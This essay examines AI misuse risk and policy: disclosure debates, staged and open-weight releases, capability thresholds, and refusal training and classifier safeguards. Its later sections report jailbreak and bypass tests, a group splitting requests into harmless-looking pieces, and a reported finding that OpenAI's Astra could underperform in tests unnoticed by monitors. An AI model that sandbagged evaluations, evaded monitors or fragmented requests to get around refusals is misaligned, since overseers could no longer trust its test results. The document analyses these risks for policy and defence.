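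In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) made the argument again after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks safety concerns take over the discussion of AI about once a year, and that words such as "superintelligence" mislead the public and hinder good law.

This objection is aimed mainly at fears of losing control of AI. It applies less well to misuse, because fraud, sexual deepfakes and state surveillance are already causing harm, and Gebru and Bender themselves listed synthetic media among the present harms. Among warnings about misuse, it counts most against those about engineered epidemics, because no known epidemic began with AI's help.

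In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about an AI catastrophe reduces worry about the harms AI causes now. They ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried people more.

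The experiments are good evidence about the public, at least in the short run, but they don't cover legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and may neglect one danger to address another. O'Donovan and colleagues make this version of the argument, writing that a few technology leaders have great power over the debate and that AI safety research has favoured speculative risks over immediate ones that fall unequally on people. But work on one danger doesn't always take time or money from another. A law against sexual deepfakes and a rule on checking DNA orders involve different officials and industries, and a legislature can pass both.

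### Who gains from the warnings?

Other critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. When Anthropic disclosed the largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025, LeCun told an alarmed US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests.

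Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse drew the same suspicion. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that the company had made more claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without question. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the complaint has some merit. Anthropic gave the applicants' institutional affiliation as one reason for concern about the application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, but didn't name the institution, so outsiders can't judge whether the concern was reasonable.

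Evidence from outside the AI companies makes some of their warnings easier to believe. Public reporting on Midnight Blizzard and official denials of Russian false stories support parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, and AISI, which sells no models, has made its own measurements of AI's hacking ability. The biological cases have no comparable outside evidence, so they deserve less confidence. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything, such as protecting people who may be innocent, but it could let independent investigators examine the records confidentially.

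The self-interest argument also assumes that companies gain by exaggerating, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe an incentive for developers to avoid finding out how dangerous their models are. If a developer builds a realistic hacking system around its own model and the system works, it may have no way to prevent that use, and would then have to admit that it is knowingly selling a tool for attackers. Anthropic's report also includes examples of ineffective bans and inconsistent refusals, which a pure advertisement would leave out.

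The companies' policy requests are mixed evidence for LeCun's suspicion. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had until then focused on measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. Some of these favour Anthropic over its rivals, but none bans open models. He now wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, which fits the suspicion better. The developer of an open-weight model would find it hard to satisfy a regulator, because anyone could remove the safeguards after release.

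The critics have interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models while LeCun worked there, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Funding may also influence research by groups with no product to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons had until recently come from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The companies' warnings about hacking, for example, have held up well under independent testing.

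### Does openness protect better than secrecy?

Ng thinks that spreading AI widely is safer than restricting it, and so does LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In October 2023 they both signed a statement organised by Mozilla. It called the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

Supporters of open models, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, draw on experience with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and repair. Open models also give AI to defenders who couldn't build their own, such as small firms and poorer countries. LeCun worries most that a few companies will control the systems everybody gets information from. He argues that if criminals have AI, the far more numerous people trying to stop them will have better AI. Ng adds that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than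 the technology itself, since the same electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

Kapoor and colleagues give more specific reasons for openness. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it. If many people relied on a single model, its faults would also affect all of them, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer chips. But the team acknowledges that openness has limits. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights. Open models also do little to reduce the market power of chipmakers, and few people can build one from scratch. Even Llama 2, released in 2023, would have cost about $6 million in computing to train.

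The comparison with software fails when a flaw has to be fixed. If the maintainers of an open-source program publish a repair for a security hole, users have every reason to install it. But if an open-weight model is found to give useful help with a pathogen, an attacker will keep the old version even after the developer publishes a safer one.

LeCun's argument from numbers also works only where defenders can act about as fast as attackers. They sometimes can in cybersecurity, as the recent repairs to the Linux kernel show. But thousands of well-meaning biologists might need months to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Having the same app as the person who made a sexual deepfake does not help the victim.

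Openness is most valuable against a seizure of power, because it gives the plotters' opponents comparable AI and lets outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties. So LeCun and Ng are right that secrecy creates dangers of its own. But a release that hinders a would-be dictator may also help a terrorist, so the case for openness depends on what the model can do.

### Common ground on malicious use

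AI ethics and AI safety researchers are less divided than their public quarrel makes them look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, all retrieved by July 2025. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and discrimination, and safety papers more with technical failures and catastrophe, but both fields increasingly studied malicious use.

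Safety researchers had done considerably more of this work, but ethics researchers had begun to study jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). They also worked on preventing impersonation with deepfakes. An engineer can work on making a model resist jailbreaks without deciding whether the most likely attacker is a fraudster or a terrorist, so people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can use each other's results.

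Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field's approach, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. About 95% of the papers didn't seriously engage with the other field. A language model classified the papers, and the two researchers checked all those it had put in the rarer categories but only 100 of those it had classed as disengaged, so they may have missed some papers that did engage.

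Of the 163 papers that addressed the other field at all, roughly two-thirds discussed the limits of technical safeguards. Researchers on both sides agreed that such safeguards work only under certain conditions, but disagreed about what those conditions are. The point they agreed on is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model can't be the main defence against its own misuse.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers differ more over open-weight models. Safety researchers study them mainly as a source of misuse, while ethics researchers are more concerned with who is accountable for them, who controls AI and who can afford to use it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the central disagreement is over how much centralised control of AI is justified. They want the two fields to work on it together, since a rule that keeps a model away from criminals also determines which companies and governments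 may have it.

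## Holding back publications and models

When researchers publish, they decide who gets a capability, usually long before any law governs access to it. They can publish everything, leave out the details that would help an attacker, share those details only with people they have vetted, delay until others have prepared, or keep the work to themselves. They can also choose separately for each part of an AI project, which may include an idea, a detailed method, code, training data, a trained model and a simple app. For example, a team can publish the idea but hold back the model.

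### When disclosure helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyze when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. A publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the same thing themselves, or to those who can't understand or use it. Attackers in between, in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, gain the most. The zone's width depends on what researchers release. Code extends it to less skilled attackers, and trained weights extend it to those who can't afford the computing power to train a model.

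Publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it and a defence is possible. Enough people must then work on the defence, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a reasonable cost.

Whether publishing a weakness reduces harm depends on how many targets can then be protected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups would find a weakness on their own, publication would let another 1,000 exploit it, and half of all attacks on unprotected targets succeed. If each group attacks once and nobody publishes, 50 attacks succeed. If publication leads to a repair that protects 95% of targets, about 28 of the 1,100 attacks succeed. If the repair protects only 80%, 110 succeed, and if no repair is possible, 550 do. Because publication multiplies the number of attackers by 11, it reduces harm only if the repair leaves fewer than one target in 11 exposed.

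Software flaws often meet that condition. Programmers can usually fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret offers less protection. Security researchers therefore tend to tell the software's maker first and the public later.

Biological weaknesses are often much harder to repair. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, decades of work had not produced a vaccine against HIV. Research on how to make a new virus may help an attacker without bringing a treatment any closer, and even a good vaccine has to reach people one by one. Some physical weaknesses are also hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

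Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often closer to these cases than to software, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. An employee obeys a cloned voice, for example, because people normally recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Tools that detect AI output are of limited help, since attackers can use them to find out which fakes go undetected. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would help misuse more than defence. They consider only security, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

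Researchers often object to withholding work that someone else will soon publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a conference or a professional body, but it is less help to a single team whose rivals have already decided to publish, because withholding its own work then protects hardly anyone.

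AI has also made the case for disclosing software flaws less clear than it was in 2020. A test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers gave it security repairs for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, it turned repairs into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In the invented example, nearly every machine is exposed in the days before an update arrives. Software makers can still publish flaws safely, but they have to deliver repairs much faster.

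### The 2018 report and GPT-2

The debate about publishing AI research owes a lot to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors published their own work in full, but they asked other researchers to consider holding some back. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. For research of special concern, they suggested assessing the risks before publication and licensing access to a technology through a central body.

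These were proposals to explore, and they set no rule for which papers to hold back. The advice to borrow from computer security also had to be applied with care. Two years later, Allan Dafoe, one of the 26, and Shevlane warned that AI researchers had borrowed the security field's conclusions without checking that they applied.

OpenAI, which employed three of the 26, tried a cautious release in February 2019. It had built GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abusive posts. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then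 one with 774 million, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Many colleagues were unimpressed. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said such models weren't dangerous. When his team published one in full, he said they were dangerous, and that this was a reason to give researchers access to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication for only about a month.

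A team at the University of Washington designed a model, Grover, to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. The team published the code and at first sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Grover could help detect its own articles, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them.

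By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found little evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay was unnecessary, that it worked, or that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. The third explanation seems most likely, since GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. The students' copy shows that the delay could not have stopped anyone determined for much longer.

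According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI had hoped to gain time to test for bias and for society to adapt. The paper warns that under staged release, outside testers may fear losing their early access if they publish something unflattering, and it proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access. A staged release also fails if the model leaks. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

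OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. From 2020 it let approved customers use the model over the internet, which allowed the company to watch for abuse and charge for access. Most of the leading closed models now work this way, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy around them comes from caution rather than commercial interest.

### Impact statements and the toxic molecules

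To make every author think about misuse, NeurIPS required papers for its 2020 conference to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. The rule didn't oblige anyone to withhold anything. Some authors complained that they could only guess at the consequences of theoretical work, and some wrote that the requirement didn't apply to them. Reviewers could refer worrying papers to ethics specialists, and the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible harms.

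Researchers also write the impact statement after they have finished the work, when they want reviewers to like it, so they have little reason to describe its worst uses in detail. The requirement includes no guidance on what to do if they find such a use.

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues published an account of how their drug-discovery software had proposed thousands of toxic molecules, but left out the molecules themselves. They complained that they had received no guidance on misuse from the machine-learning field, and admitted that in decades of work they had never thought about it. They suggested offering such models through an online service instead of as downloads, and setting up a hotline for reporting people who seemed to be designing poisons.

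Leaving out the list made sense, since it was the only part that would have helped a chemist who couldn't run the software. Omitting it did little to stop someone who could run the software, because the change to the software was simple enough to describe in a sentence. But the article may well have done more good than harm. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a warning is most useful when the people who could build defences haven't noticed the danger, and Urbina and colleagues hadn't noticed it themselves.

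### Vetting the people who ask for data

A team led by Microsoft researchers found a more elaborate solution for a study published in Science in October 2025. The team had used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, producing more than 70,000 variants. The variants had different sequences but were meant to keep the original shape and function. Many of them got past the software that DNA companies use to recognise dangerous orders.

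The researchers found the weakness in 2023 and told the software's makers and some government officials before they told the public. They then helped write patches. The patched tools still missed, on average, about 3% of the variants most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

The researchers withheld the sequences and some of the code when they published. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the material and checks who is asking for it and why. It sorts the material into tiers, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous ones, and Microsoft gave it money to keep the service running. The journal Science accepted the arrangement, although it normally expects authors to make their data available to all readers.

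This was close to how security researchers handle software flaws. It worked here too because, although the danger was biological, the weakness was in a few computer programs whose makers could repair them. The arrangement also lets other scientists check the results, which they couldn't do if the team had destroyed the data.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, was less satisfied. He told MIT Technology Review that the test seemed weak and that the repaired tools still failed too often. He expects that designers will always find ways to disguise a sequence, and that the defences will therefore have to be built into the AI models.

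### Removing dangerous data before training

Developers can also publish a model but try to keep it from learning dangerous material. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this in 2025 with Evo 2, a model that learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. The institute removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, then released the weights publicly. Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

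The model could still learn about viruses that infect bacteria, which the institute had left in the training data. Researchers later used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for such viruses, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The filter therefore preserved useful abilities, but it kept a tool from researchers working on vaccines for human diseases as well as from any attackers.

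Filtering is weak protection if someone can retrain the model on the missing data. James Black and colleagues showed this later in 2025 by retraining Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it hadn't seen. It could also identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system, but only slightly better than guessing (it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1). The data are public, so the filter mostly stops people who don't know how to retrain a model. The modest score suggests that even skilled people may not recover everything the model would have learned without the filter.

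The results for language models are more encouraging. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from a small language model's training data. The model's other abilities barely declined, and it still hadn't regained the knowledge after the team retrained it on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The safeguards of models that had only learned to refuse failed after far less retraining. But the filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the internet would get around the filter by looking the information up. Filtering also seems less suited to hacking than to biology, because a model that learns to find and repair flaws in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them.

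### A hacking model for defenders first

Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. On 7 April 2026 it gave a preview only to a group of technology and security companies, because it feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. Anthropic wanted the partners to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

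Anthropic disclosed the model's abilities in a 244-page description, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) notes was the first it had issued for a model it wasn't selling. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog many software developers read, approved of restricting access to security researchers, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

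Anthropic's plan suited the problem better than OpenAI's did in 2019. OpenAI hoped that society would somehow adapt to machine-written text, while Anthropic's partners could repair flaws and send the fixes to many users. The plan did less for hospitals and small firms, which weren't partners and often install fixes late. It also let a private company decide whose defences came first.

The restriction could only delay the spread of this hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If two companies can make the same jump in the same month, neither can keep the ability scarce for long on its own. Both companies now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according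 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

Defenders seem to have used the time, since the maintainers of Linux and other software have repaired flaws at an extraordinary rate, but it may not have been enough. So many critical flaws came to light in late October, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He is a prominent supporter of open models, so his doubts carry some weight. But he also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working, because one would expect many disclosures if defenders were finding flaws before criminals did.

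### The dispute over open weights

A company that restricts a model can open it up later, but once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. Open models may also have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. AISI tested another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got around its occasional refusals just by asking again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but that this resistance doesn't matter once somebody runs the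 model on their own machines.

Supporters reply that open weights protect people too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A victim can run such a model on its own computers, without sending details of the break-in to another firm. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, because the benefit depends largely on the defender's expertise, and most hospitals have no AI engineers, while Hugging Face has some of the best in the world.

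Open weights also let outsiders find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. Black and colleagues could show how weak Evo 2's filter was only because they could retrain the model. The discovery couldn't protect anyone from the copies already in circulation, but it warned other developers not to rely on the same method.

Competition is a further benefit. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a Claude model of similar ability. Low prices help schools and small firms, but they also help criminals. So far, companies seem willing to pay to develop models and then give them away, despite economists' usual worry that nobody would. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out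 of computing power. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own computers and spread it much further.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports her view alongside a dispute between Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who is more cautious. Each man's opinion matches his company's interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic loses customers to free ones. In September Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Epoch AI's Firefox test, published a month later, supports at least part of that argument.

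Some people want American companies to publish safer open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it publishes its own. Safer American models could give honest users a better default, but an attacker could still choose the least safe model available.

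### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a restricted release can delay misuse. Epoch AI found that, in general ability, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking looks somewhat wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

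Scores on individual tests can make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came third, behind those two, on a test of turning flaws into attacks. These were Z.ai's own comparisons on public tests, which developers can prepare for. Epoch AI's figure combines several tests and puts GLM-5.3, released in August, about level with the closed models of early 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview made.

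If open models also took six or seven months to make that jump, the first would have been due in October or November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict this, because open models may not repeat a sudden advance at the usual pace. They might take longer, but anyone responsible for a hospital's network would be unwise to count on a delay.

### What developers of open models do before release

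Until recently, most developers of open models published the weights when a model was ready or soon after. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Z.ai also added filters and monitoring to its own service and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

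Two weeks is enough time to find out how dangerous a model is, and perhaps to warn the makers of a few programs, but far too short for thousands of organisations to repair their systems. The delay also did nothing to limit how people could use the model once it was published, and by late October Epoch AI's researchers were using it to attack Firefox.

In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This could prevent misuse better than a refusal, because a user can't switch on an ability the model lacks. But a model that still programs well has most of the underlying skill, and someone with enough computing power may be able to train the rest back in. Independent testers would have to try retraining the model to find out how hard that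 is.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, published a general policy on 3 December. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company tests every model it intends to publish for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It runs these tests without the filters that protect its own service, since people who download the weights won't have them. This is an important improvement on testing only the protected version, which would make an open model look much safer than it is.

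DeepSeek then compares the model with its rivals in each area. A model weaker than the best open one is level L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary safety tests. A model that equals or beats the best open one but doesn't match the best closed ones is L2, and needs further analysis, stricter protective measures and the approval of an ethics committee. A model that matches the best closed ones is L3, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits.

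The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and nobody outside DeepSeek can yet check whether it keeps its own. Chinese law might eventually compel them to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

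DeepSeek in effect judges marginal risk by comparing its models with those of rivals, so each new open model raises the baseline for judging the next. The same model that needs the committee's approval today could fall into L1 a few months later because another company had published a better one.

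## Testing models and blocking misuse

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can decide, request by request, what the model does and for whom. The strictest controls cost money and get in the way of honest users, so the largest developers promise to add them only once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a model can do or help somebody do, while DeepSeek sets its thresholds by comparing its models with those of rivals.

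### What the thresholds measure

In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a model reaches the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with basic training in science or engineering to obtain, make or use such a weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its "High" level for biology and chemistry in almost the same way in 2025, as meaningful help for a novice with some technical background in creating a known threat.

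Both companies measure that help against the tools available in a fixed year, 2023 for Anthropic and 2021 for OpenAI. This keeps a model from counting as safe just because the previous year's model was nearly as dangerous.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber ability depends on whether the model itself can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can check this directly by running an attack program and seeing whether it works. They can't check the biological thresholds the same way, because no one is going to test whether a beginner with a chatbot can finish a real weapon. Developers instead use substitutes such as question sets, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks, and then have to judge how much of the improvement would carry over to building a weapon.

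None of the three thresholds is numerical. Companies may differ on what counts as "significantly" rather than "slightly", and each developer decides which word applies to its own product.

### When testers can't rule danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. The model did clearly better on the main tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 was over the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer show that the model didn't need them. "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

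Anthropic's policy applies the stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. This makes sense when good evidence arrives slowly. In the Active Site trial, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the result was still ambiguous. A company that waited for proof of danger would often release its next model before it had an answer about the last one. Anthropic also wanted to practise with the protections before it was sure it needed them, and it reserved the right to relax them if further tests were reassuring.

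OpenAI took the same approach to biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models were getting close to "High" in June 2025, and the company set out the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it treated ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a browser and a computer, as "High", although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm.

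The cyber rating also began in doubt, but the final decision had firmer evidence behind it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" ability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had reached a decision, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and went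 from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding in less than four weeks, and AISI's later tests on its Zero Energy range support the rating. Biology has no equally quick way to settle the matter, so a developer may have to act on "cannot rule out" for years. That is prudent, but it makes the rating less informative, because a model that barely causes concern may carry the same label as one that could coach a beginner through the work.

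The companies also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and can change the rules. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard's security measures no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The change may have been realistic, since few companies could stop a sophisticated insider, but it also made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic had to meet it.

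Testers also assume that the model does its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This finding came from experiments in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. It isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its cyber tests, where it scored very highly. The ability to underperform unnoticed matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold.

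Developers can release a model despite a high rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September, two days after declaring it "Critical". The thresholds mostly determine the conditions under which people may use a model, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whether the safeguards work.

### Refusals and filters

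The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. Developers show it many examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to recognise similar ones. This needs no extra equipment, and the model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse. But it usually can't tell who is asking, or what the same person asked in another session. That limitation allowed the weapons group in Yemen to divide its work into harmless-looking pieces.

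OpenAI tested Astra on a set of hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got through, which matters if an attacker keeps trying. If ten independent attempts each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that monitor requests and answers in real time and can stop an exchange. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about CBRN weapons. It deliberately limited its ASL-3 classifiers to blocking extended help with these weapons. They aren't meant to deal with other crimes or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

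The filters' results depend on what Anthropic tests them with. Before the release of Opus 4, they blocked every exchange taken from an internal trial in which people had planned a biological attack. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of another public question set. Both tests leave out the most dangerous material, so these lower figures aren't really failures. The filters also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. The testers used disguises that Anthropic already knew about, so that figure is less impressive than it looks.

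A public contest gives better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic invited people to bypass an earlier version of the filters and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. Their answers scored about 30% lower for relevant detail than those of a model without filters, although this may be because people moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic warns that the filters it actually uses may be weaker, since they are smaller and it tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

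People with enough skill and patience can bypass any of these safeguards some of the time. Anthropic plans to make this slow and to detect it quickly. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reports a general way to bypass its filters, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets. It can train a new filter on a reported attack in under an hour, though testing and installing it may take days. Anthropic therefore expected an effective, publicly known bypass to exist on at most 10–20% of days.

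That would protect well against someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic thinks a beginner would. The company admits that it protects less well against someone who needs only a little help. A trained biologist with one difficult step left may be in that position.

Stronger filters also block more legitimate work. When Anthropic retrained a filter on newly discovered attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on test sets that included one of graduate-level biology. Anthropic thought it could block fewer harmless questions by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. OpenAI also told users to expect Astra's safeguards to interrupt them, sometimes during work with no obvious connection to security.

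### Rare attackers among millions of users

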